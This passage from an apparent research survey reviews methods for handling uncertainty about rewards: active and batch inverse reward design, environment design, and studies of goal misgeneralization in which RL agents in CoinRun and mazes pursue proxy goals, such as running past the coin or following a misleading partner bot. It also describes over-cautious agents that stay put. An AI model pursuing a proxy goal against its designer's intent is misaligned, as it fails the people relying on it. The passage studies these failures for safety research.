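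In a separate experiment with 10,000 candidates, Mindermann and colleagues tested whether query size mattered without active selection. They compared small random queries with the large queries of plain inverse reward design, which they repeated 20 times so that both methods got the same number of answers. Large queries did better at first because they quickly revealed the best behaviour in the training environment, but small queries had lower test regret after as few as five queries.

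In all these tests, the agent used the spread of its belief to choose questions but planned its actions in the test environments with only the mean. The low regret therefore shows that the questions brought the mean close to the truth, but not whether the remaining uncertainty would have helped a cautious planner.

### A confident belief in the wrong kind of reward

The true reward in the experiments so far was a weighted sum, as the agent assumed. Mindermann and colleagues also tested a quadratic true reward, with hundreds of additional terms for interactions between features. Alice's reward would have such a term if she disliked a stop much more when it came in the middle of the night.

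The questions still offered only weighted sums, but the agent can learn about interactions from the answers because its inference depends on the behaviour a proxy produces, not on the proxy's formula. For example, if Alice rejects a reward function that would leave her in an airport at 3 a.m., the agent can count this as evidence for an interaction. When its candidates included quadratic rewards, feature queries worked well and again beat both random queries and plain inverse reward design.

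When Mindermann and colleagues restricted the candidates to weighted sums, they got the misspecified belief mentioned earlier, with low entropy but high test regret.

For example, suppose Alice minds neither a daytime stop nor a nonstop red-eye, but would pay $10 to avoid a stop on a red-eye. The true penalties for these three kinds of flight are 0, 0 and 10. No weighted sum of "stop" and "red-eye" can produce them, and the closest by least squares gives each feature a weight of −3.3. As an agent fits such a sum to more flights, it becomes more certain of those weights. It will then pay up to $3 to spare Alice a daytime stop that she doesn't mind.

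Choosing questions by information gain does not protect against this error. The formula averages over the agent's candidates, so it favours questions that distinguish one weighted sum from another and gives the agent no reason to ask whether any weighted sum fits. For the same reason, low entropy is a poor signal to stop asking.

### Batches of environments

Even with the right candidates, an agent that asks about only one environment cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing there. Mindermann and colleagues suggested designing new environments to fix this, along the lines of repeated inverse reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) instead had the agent collect new environments during deployment. The agent stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch, asks questions about the whole batch, and carries its updated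 belief over to the next batch.

Liampas adapted the code of Mindermann and colleagues to a 12-by-12 gridworld. Each query offers five reward functions, and the agent selects the query with the highest expected gain over a batch of environments. A simulated human then answers the query separately for each environment. Liampas counts each answer as one inference, so a query about a batch of five environments counts as five inferences.

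With a single environment, the agent came close to optimal performance after about 50 inferences but never fully identified the true reward. With batches, it found the reward in all three configurations:

| Environments per batch | Queries per batch | Inferences needed | Environments seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The last column follows from the other three. The number of inferences varied by a factor of three, but in each case the agent had seen 10 to 15 different environments when it found the reward. In the slowest configuration, the agent had not found the reward after 25 inferences about the first five environments, but it did after the first query about a new batch. These results support Liampas's conclusion that asking about several environments teaches the agent more than asking many questions about one. But there is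 only one result per configuration, so chance may account for some of the differences.

When the designer gave a single answer for the whole batch of environments in preliminary runs, the agent's belief never settled on a reward. One reward function may do best in some environments and worst in others. Similarly, earlier work found that people design better rewards for one environment at a time.

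In another experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier environments. The agent still reached optimal performance after about 40 inferences. Liampas takes this as evidence that the agent can adapt quickly to unforeseen features, but the result may have another explanation. The six batches each had five environments and two queries, so the last batch began after 50 inferences. If every batch introduced new features, as Liampas describes, the agent was performing optimally before it had seen some of them.

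It could probably do so because the true reward was on a finite list. Suppose the list contains a million random weightings, with each weight between −9 and 9, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. If the agent narrows five of the weights to a range of one unit each, only about 0.5 wrong candidates will match those ranges on average (10⁶/18⁵). The agent can then infer the weights of all the other features, including those it has never encountered. A short list acts as a very strong prior linking familiar features to unfamiliar ones, but no real designer's preferences come from such a list.

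### The price of caution

Liampas also compared a cautious planner with one that used the mean reward. The cautious planner either subtracted a multiple of the variance from each state's mean reward or took the lowest reward from a sample of 10 or 100 candidates. Subtracting one times the variance gave the best combination of low variance and low regret. In the experiment with new features, it roughly halved the variance of the total reward while the agent was still very unsure.

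However, the cautious agent collected less true reward than the mean planner until it had found the true reward, after which the difference disappeared. On one of the maps Liampas shows, two of the more extreme versions stayed near the starting position. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", valuing certainty so much that the agent ignores its goal. A large enough penalty can even make an agent choose harm. Suppose one action has a certain reward of −5, while another has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. If the penalty is 1 times the variance, the uncertain action scores −1, and the agent takes it. If the penalty is 100 times the variance, the uncertain action scores −397, and the agent chooses the certain loss.

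The lower variance is weak evidence of safety because Liampas calculated it from the agent's own belief. The agent expected fewer surprises, but it may not have done less harm by the true reward. The comparison of rewards, though, is somewhat unfair to the cautious planner. The theorem by Ghosh and colleagues implies that planning with the mean is the best policy on average if the true reward is a random draw from the agent's candidates, so caution can't increase average reward in such a simulation. Caution could have helped if some mistakes had been irreparable, or if unfamiliar features had been worse than the prior implied.

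Liampas carried out the study alone as part of a fellowship and simulated all of the designer's answers. Once the agent asks about an environment it met in deployment, that environment becomes part of its training. Liampas measured performance on a separate set of test environments, but in deployment the agent would have to act in each new environment before receiving any answers about it. The questions can keep the agent from repeating a mistake with lava, but how it acts in the first encounter still depends on its prior and planner.

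### Choosing environments in advance

An agent can avoid some of these first encounters by choosing, before deployment, the environments in which a human shows it what to do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) tested this in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their algorithm looks for the environment where the best policy under the current belief has the highest expected regret, so it ignores uncertainty that makes no difference to behaviour.

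One of their tests was a maze with lava and three possible goals. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so her demonstrations don't reveal the other two. The algorithm moved obstacles so that she had to take different routes. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and the strips of lava. Three random mazes were not enough to locate them all, and some random mazes had no solution.

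Kleine Buening and colleagues also used a continuous maze and three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied. They kept 10 test environments separate from the 20 available for demonstrations, and gave every method 50 demonstrations. The scores below are averages over the test environments, where 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
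|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |

Several environments were better than one for all three robots. Choosing the environments deliberately helped further only in the maze and for Swimmer, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the maze, more demonstrations in a single environment made no significant difference. Learning a reward was not always the best approach. On Swimmer, two algorithms that simply imitated the expert scored 110 and 130 in the test.

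Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved why demonstrations in the same environments eventually stop helping. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments and then picks the one expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain. Suppose it collects m demonstrations in each of n rounds. Under the assumptions of the theorem, its loss in a new environment P is at most about

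d²/(n × m) + g(P) × B²

up to constants and logarithms. (This simplifies their formula, in which two different measures of dimension take the place of d².) Here d is roughly the number of independent aspects of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and B is a limit on the size of the weights. The quantity g(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour in P depends on aspects that none of them reveals.

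More demonstrations shrink only the first term. If P lets the demonstrator reach the third terrain but no available environment does, g(P) can be positive, and the second term remains however many demonstrations there are. Only a different set of environments can reduce it. If the available environments reveal everything that matters in P, the second term is zero.

The method was tested on random environments with 20 states, using 100 simulated demonstrations and 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments were about equally different from one another, the largest loss in the test was 0.18 for learning from one environment, 0.032 for cycling through all ten and 0.029 for choosing actively. When some were nearly redundant and others unusual, the losses were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.13. Most of the reduction in loss therefore came from using several environments in the first case,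 but from choosing among them actively in the second.

The two algorithms treat impossible tasks differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule avoids environments the demonstrator cannot solve, where every policy does about equally badly, and they count this as an advantage. Villin and colleagues found that their algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were all out of reach. Their simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the cells she could reach were worth the same. A human might give up instead, and the algorithm would need a way to interpret that.

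### Questions for people

No published study appears to have tested active inverse reward design or its batch version with human designers, but several have tested similar methods. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the closest precedent for feature queries, combined comparisons with questions about features in a laboratory study of driving style. The rewards learned this way were significantly closer to the participants' own preferences than those learned from comparisons alone.

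In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) combined inverse reward design with a choice of environments. After the designer writes a reward, the robot proposes a new environment, chosen by expected information gain, and the designer writes or revises a reward for it. In their driving task, a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, this method led to lower regret in separate deployment environments than proposing random traffic situations or the most crowded ones. One useful proposal was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

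He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. The rewards designed with the robot's proposals caused the fewest violations in the deployment environments. Some proposals that the experts rated as the worst failures violated none of the criteria, for example when the car narrowly avoided a collision, so a simple search for violations would have missed them.

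In Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, the robot imagines environments instead of selecting existing ones.

The method samples candidate rewards from its belief and finds the best path under each. It then adjusts the environment, for example by changing grass to gravel, until two of the paths make an informative comparison. In simulations, a version that used a fixed environment either learned more slowly or ended up with a less accurate reward.

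Tung and colleagues also tested the method with 25 people, who answered six questions in each of two tasks. The median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 for moving a cup across a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. When the questions used random paths in randomly changed environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found the method's questions easier to answer. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also reported better performance in new environments, which these correlations don't measure.

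Tung and colleagues told the participants what the robot should avoid, so the participants did not express their own preferences. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has a similar limitation, since its participants saw the correct path. In its second study, 60 people designed rewards for a robot arm that moved near a person and a vase. Designing a separate reward for each environment again led to lower regret than designing a single reward for all of them. Further experiments in gridworlds showed that environments were more informative if few reward functions produced the correct path. People needed more time to design a reward for such an environment, but the reward worked better in other environments.

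All these methods use environments that someone has supplied or described with a list of adjustable parameters. The delivery robot can ask about gravel because gravel is one of its options. He and Dragan note that their method works best if the development environments include every kind of situation the robot will meet, and that a drastically different deployment environment could still cause unexpected failures.

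## Neural-network agents tested on unseen levels

Unlike an agent that asks a designer questions, most agents built from deep neural networks don't keep an explicit set of candidate rewards. They learn from a fixed reward signal, and whatever they have learned about the goal is spread over a very large number of network parameters. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty of these agents with an ensemble. Games with automatically generated levels suit tests on unseen levels because researchers can hold back as many levels as they like.

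### Lava on new maps

In an early experiment of this kind, Kenton and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents avoid a danger they had encountered in training when placed on new maps. Each map was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. In the easier version, the agent saw the whole map. In the harder one, it saw only the three-by-three area around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and entering the lava counted as a catastrophe.

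DQN agents that performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training maps still sometimes walked into lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to average the Q estimates of an ensemble of nine networks and take the action with the highest average. In one position they illustrate, moving left leads into lava. One network's Q estimate is highest for that move, but the ensemble's average is highest for a safe one.

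The other remedy was a "blocker", a separate network that learned from the agent's training experience to recognise moves that lead straight into lava. If the blocker assigned the agent's preferred move more than a 50% chance of being catastrophic, the agent tried its next-best move. If every move failed the check, the episode ended.

Both remedies reduced catastrophes, even after training on very few maps, but did not eliminate them. Kenton and colleagues plotted the rates for 1 to 1,000 training maps without giving exact figures. The scale goes up to 9% of new maps in the main chart, which covers the harder version, and up to 12% in the more complete charts. Agents that saw the whole map reached the goal more often but had about the same rate of catastrophes. With more than 100 training maps, an agent with a blocker but no ensemble solved fewer new maps than the plain agent, possibly because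 the blocker raised too many false alarms.

The ensemble agent acted only on its networks' average, so it did not become more careful when the networks disagreed. Its advantage came from cancelling out individual networks' mistakes.

### Jumps that take several steps

Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. They trained ensembles of five agents with PPO on between 10 and 200 levels. This time, averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels.

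They suggest an explanation on the website of OATML, their research group at Oxford. In the gridworld, every move takes effect immediately. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the agent cannot change where it lands once it is in the air. An ensemble that averages its members separately at each step may produce a sequence of actions that none of them would have chosen.

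For example, suppose a monster is pacing in front of the agent. Three of the five agents would run for five steps and jump over it, and the other two would stand still for five steps until the monster turned away. Both plans work, but if the combined agent runs with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise stands still, it completes one of the two plans only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Picking one of the five agents at the start and following it throughout would avoid this problem.

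Kenton and colleagues only suspected that this was the cause, but a later result is consistent with that explanation. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, a simple ensemble did beat PPO in Maze, a game without momentum.

The agents had also trained on few levels for this game. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some overfitting even with 16,000.

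### Predicting a catastrophe

An ensemble that cannot prevent accidents might still warn of them, so that a human can take over. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the score

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of the reward still to come, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are adjustable weights. Suppose all five estimates are 6 at one moment, and at another they are 10, 10, 8, 2 and 0. The average is 6 both times, but σ is 0 at the first moment and about 4.2 at the second. If disagreement is a sign of danger, a score that includes σ should give better warnings than one based on μ alone.

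The agents played 1,000 new levels, and each score was judged by how many catastrophes it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Including σ clearly improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on 200 levels or when the task was to predict a catastrophe within the next ten steps. Predictions over ten steps were also worse in general.

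A warning one step ahead is often of little use in this game. An agent about to land in lava jumped several steps earlier, and a human who takes over in mid-air can't save it. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, but disagreement improved predictions less that far ahead.

Like the gridworld experiments, these measured only value uncertainty, and only on levels from the same distribution as the training levels. Even good predictions would therefore be weak evidence that disagreement can reveal an unknown reward.

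The test also could not show which goal the agents had learned. In standard CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, both in training and in the test, so an agent that had learned only to reach the end would have done just as well as one that had learned to get the coin.

### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place. This separated the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since it gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else during training.

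The training levels had different obstacles, monsters and layouts, so the agents learned to handle new levels. But they could not learn to tell the coin from the end of the level, because the coin was always there. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and randomising its position in more levels reduced the misses further.

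They found similar behaviour in three other games:

- **A maze with cheese in the top right corner.** When the cheese was somewhere else in the test, the agent still went to the corner.
- **A maze with a yellow line as the goal.** In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to get there.
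- **A maze with keys and chests.** Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

In the yellow-line maze, unlike in the others, training doesn't settle which choice is correct. The designer may care about lines or about yellow things. A belief over rewards would include both possibilities, but the trained agent nearly always acted on one of them.

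The first maze also shows that agents can keep relying on a proxy despite some evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. Agents did better as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until it was quite large. By then, heading for the corner was no longer the best policy even in training. The lemma by Friedl and colleagues covers only agents that are optimal in training, so the risk in practice is somewhat wider than the lemma implies.

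All of these researchers set out to produce the failure, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a case that arose without anyone trying to cause it. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit several locations in the right order, and a partner bot sometimes showed it the way. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that chose the worst possible order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe its penalties.

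### Ensembles that agree on the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues found that the misdirected behaviour was consistent across random seeds, the starting points that differ from one training run to the next. An ordinary ensemble gets its variety from these differences. If every run produces an agent that heads to the right, the ensemble's members will agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that they have learned the intended goal.

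Suppose a Bayesian agent considers "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally likely after training. A coin in the middle of the level is then worth either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, so the agent can tell that the coin matters. Now suppose that each training run has a 99% chance of producing an agent that values only the end. There is about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that all five members of an ensemble will value only the end, in which case their estimates of the coin's value will have a standard deviation of 0. The training data are equally ambiguous in both cases, but the ensemble only shows which goals the training method tends to produce, and the method can produce a simple proxy nearly every time.

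The warning score U could fail for the same reason. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the location where the coin used to be. If five critics share this mistake, their estimates will probably be high and close together when the agent has left the coin behind and is approaching the right-hand wall.

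One way around this is to train models to differ. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, which searches for several rewards that fit the training data but differ in the new environment. Their agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward, and the algorithm compared these observations with the agent's training experience. It produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

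One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a human looked at a picture of success under each candidate and picked the right one. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
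| Uses the candidate a human picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent did barely better than one that always moves right, which often reaches the coin because it lies in the way. Keeping both candidate rewards helped, and a single answer from a human helped about as much again. However, the agent with the chosen candidate also practised for 100,000 steps on test levels, using the reward it had inferred instead of the real one. The standard agent had no such practice, so part of the difference may come from familiarity with the new levels. Even the best agent missed the coin more than a quarter of the time.

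### Calling on a mentor

The theorems on asking for help assume that an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent can do so. They trained the agent with the coin at the right-hand end, then put it in levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the agent asked for help, it took the action chosen by a mentor, a second agent that had trained on such levels. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 levels.

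At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when it gave no action a high probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of this uncertainty and set the thresholds for asking from the agent's behaviour in training. All five helped the agent get the coin more often, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others.

But the agent mostly asked too late. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, and it asked most often when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to run right, because a misplaced coin doesn't make its next move less clear, but at the wall it has nothing left to do.

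Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. They gave it either the raw image or the agent's internal representation (the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network). The detector worked clearly better than the measures of indecision when given the internal representation, but only slightly better when given the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

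They then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random moments. For the same number of questions, random asking did significantly better than the measures of indecision and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it worked because it spread the mentor's help over the whole level. If an agent asks at random in 10% of steps and passes the coin after 50 steps, it will have received advice about five times by then, while an agent that asks only at the wall will have received none. The better results with a mentor are therefore poor evidence that the agent recognised when it needed help.

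To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. A real agent would not have this option. Both controllers did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor acting alone, but they asked at different times:

| What the controller sees | Asks when the coin is visible | Asks when it is not |
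|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The controller that received the raw image had learned to ask about coins. The controller that received the agent's internal representation instead asked near ledges, where coins often lay and where the agent might jump over them. Its decisions did not seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably did not include the coin, because the agent could earn its reward in training without paying attention to the coin.

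This evidence is indirect and concerns only one layer of the network. But if it is correct, no measure based on that layer can detect a misplaced coin. The guarantees by Plaut and colleagues also would not hold if the agent measured distance in that layer, for the same reason they do not hold when its sensors cannot distinguish the third terrain from dirt.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

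Another approach is to find levels where the goals call for different behaviour and train on them before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this can prevent the failure under idealised conditions. The method applies the minimax-regret rule to levels instead of rewards. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's true reward falls furthest below the best policy's, and the agent trains on those. The reward itself is not uncertain, because the training signal is correct on every level.

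The paper first considers ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed set of levels. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. No training method finds the exact optimum, so the theorem covers any policy within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and does badly on the true goal.

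A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α (say, 0.01). If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the policy can lose more than 0.5 on each, its average loss there can exceed 0.45.

For minimax regret training, the second theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε in deployment. The agent sees which level it is on, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum loses at most ε on each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of these levels in deployment.

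Training to maximise worst-case reward, rather than to minimise worst-case regret, would not give this guarantee. If some mazes have no solution, every policy scores zero on them, so the adversary can keep choosing them and the agent learns nothing about its goal. Regret on these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The experiments tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and all the test levels were distinguishing levels.

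With ordinary training, agents in the corner and keys games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had prevented most failures in CoinRun with 2%, so no single percentage is safe for all games.

The regret-based methods collected levels on which the agent had high regret and trained it on those. In the corner game, all of them prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. The best version also made small random changes to the collected levels and used a separate program to calculate the highest achievable reward on each level. This version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

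A designer will rarely have such a program. The alternative was to estimate regret as the highest reward the agent had achieved on a level minus what it usually achieved there. This estimate can be far too low if the agent has never played the level well. Suppose the best possible reward is 1, but the agent usually gets 0.4 and its best so far is 0.45. Its regret is 0.6, but the estimate is only 0.05, so the adversary will probably discard the level. In the keys game, the agent was unlikely to get a high reward on a distinguishing level by chance, because there were few chests to open. With this estimate, the version that changed levels did worse there than ordinary training.

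The method failed for a different reason when distinguishing levels were so rare that none came up, since it then had none to keep for training. In the main experiments, the changes made to levels did not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. When the researchers allowed changes that did, the method could work even if the original training levels included no distinguishing levels.

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can find or construct. It also requires a correct reward signal on those levels, and the paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A flight assistant trained this way on Alice's original proxy would become very good at finding cheap flights, but minimizing regret under that proxy would not teach it to take red-eyes into account.

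### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If a training method tends to produce certain goals, a designer might be able to predict them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. The main analysis used 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. To model how goals develop, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained an irrelevant object, making 298 in total.

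In the test, each agent entered mazes with two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one it reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach.

They first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

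P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so an agent chooses an object 73% of the time if its score is one point higher. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Nothing in training required the agents to have such consistent preferences. This figure measures how well some of an agent's test choices predict its others, so it does not show how well a designer could have predicted them from training alone.

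Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, and they learned to value crosses most readily. The yellow-line agent of Langosco and colleagues preferred colour to shape, so a designer can't assume that neural networks always favour one or the other. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second object's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

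Brown and Young's model reproduces these patterns with a few numbers per agent. Each feature has a value, and in the simplest version an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a target.

Suppose the target is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 points equally between its features, so "red" rises to 3 and "diamond" to 1, while "cross" stays at 2. Between a black cross and a black diamond, this agent prefers the cross, although it trained on the diamond last. With the training order reversed, it would prefer the diamond.

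The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, all shared across the 298 agents. Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives, including random guessing and a model that considered only the last stage of training, and theirs came closest to the agents' actual choices in every comparison. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

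These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each combination. The method also needs test data from similar agents before it can predict anything about a new one. Brown and Young could collect these data because every test object combined colours and shapes that they had listed in advance.

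## Caution where rewards were never observed

The ensembles in these games mostly estimated values or voted on actions. An ensemble can represent uncertainty about the reward itself if its members predict rewards. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen and colleagues combined such an ensemble with risk-averse planning to test whether an agent would become cautious without any information about which states or actions were safe. The agent trained with rewards in one environment, then had to act in a new one where it received none.

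### The k worst of N reward models

The agent first trains an ensemble of reward models on data from the familiar environment. It then computes a policy for the novel environment by repeating four steps:

1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Estimate what the current policy would earn under each, and keep the k models under which it earns least.
3. Average the rewards that these k models predict.
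4. Shift the policy towards actions that would have earned more than the policy did under this average.

For the last step, the agent keeps a running total for each action of how much it would have gained by switching to that action, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. For example, totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

The designer chooses k and N. With k = N, the agent plans with the average reward, and with k = 1 and a large N, it comes close to planning for the worst case. In between, the method approximates conditional value at risk over the worst k/N of the belief. The method takes a lot of computation because each iteration uses new models, so 100 iterations with N = 20 require 2,000 networks.

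Suppose ten reward models predict what the agent would earn for naming the digit in a picture that shows a boot. Four of them predict 1 for "8", and the other six each predict 1 for a different digit. Each model predicts 0 for every other digit and 0.25 for asking for help. On average, "8" earns 0.4, so with k = N = 10 the agent answers "8". With k = 1, only the least favourable model counts, and it predicts 0 for "8", so the agent asks for help. Guessing evenly among the seven digits predicted to earn 1 would earn an average of 1/7 under every model, still less than 0.25.

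Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that the method also works for tasks without a fixed end, provided the agent knows how its actions affect the state. The bound on the gap between the method's best policy and the optimum for the chosen k and N shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations. For the digit task, the bound is about 1.6 after 100 iterations (at 95% confidence), which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In practice, the policies' values levelled off early. The optimum here is the best policy under the ensemble's belief, which may be wrong.

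### Digits, clothes and letters

In the first task, the agent saw pictures of handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Naming the right digit earned a reward of 1, and naming a wrong one earned 0. The eleventh action, which the researchers called "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The agent saw only action numbers, so it had no hint that this action was special. After training on 60,000 digits, it faced new digits, handwritten letters and pictures of clothing.

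The researchers computed policies in two ways. In one, the agent found a single policy for the whole set of pictures, and each reward model counted as good or bad by its average over the set. In the other, it solved the problem separately for each picture. The most cautious agent, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help this often:

| Pictures | Whole set at once | One picture at a time |
|---|---|---|
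| New digits | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

It still named at least 96.9% of the new digits correctly. An agent that relied on one reward model asked for help with about 2% of the clothes and 1% of the letters.

The large difference between the columns arises because averaging over many pictures hides the models' disagreement about each one. Suppose each of 20 models has a 40% chance of predicting a reward of 1 for a guess about any one picture, and otherwise predicts 0. For a single picture, at least one model will almost certainly predict 0, so asking looks better in the worst case. But over 10,000 pictures, every model's average is close to 0.4. Even the lowest will be about 0.39 if their errors are independent, so guessing looks better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar difference in Lavaland, where taking the worst case at each step protected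 the robot better than taking it over the whole path.

When the cautious agent did not ask about a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, as "o" resembles 0 and "s" resembles 5. The networks are unlikely to disagree about a shape they have seen thousands of times. Whether naming the digit was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately defined no reward for the novel pictures and judged only whether the agent's behaviour looked cautious, so nobody can calculate its test regret.

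### How an agent can learn that an action is safe

The method works here because the networks' reward predictions for the help action agree. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that if training favours small weights even slightly, the weights linking a picture to the predicted reward for help will shrink towards zero. Only a constant of 0.25 remains, so the networks predict the same reward for help whether the picture shows a boot or a digit. The researchers did not add an explicit penalty on large weights, so any preference for small ones must have come from the training algorithm.

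An agent with too little data may not learn this, and so may fail to be cautious when it has the most reason to be. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the training rewards, so the agent could no longer learn from one example that the help action always earned the same reward on average. When the reward models had trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k relative to N did not make the agent more cautious with novel pictures, because it was too unsure about the help action as well. With 10% of the digits, caution returned and was even stronger than with the full set.

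The cautious agents asked more often when the reward for asking was 0.5 than when it was 0.1. At 0.5, they asked about almost every novel picture, but the most cautious agent also asked about 7.6% of new digits when it considered them one at a time.

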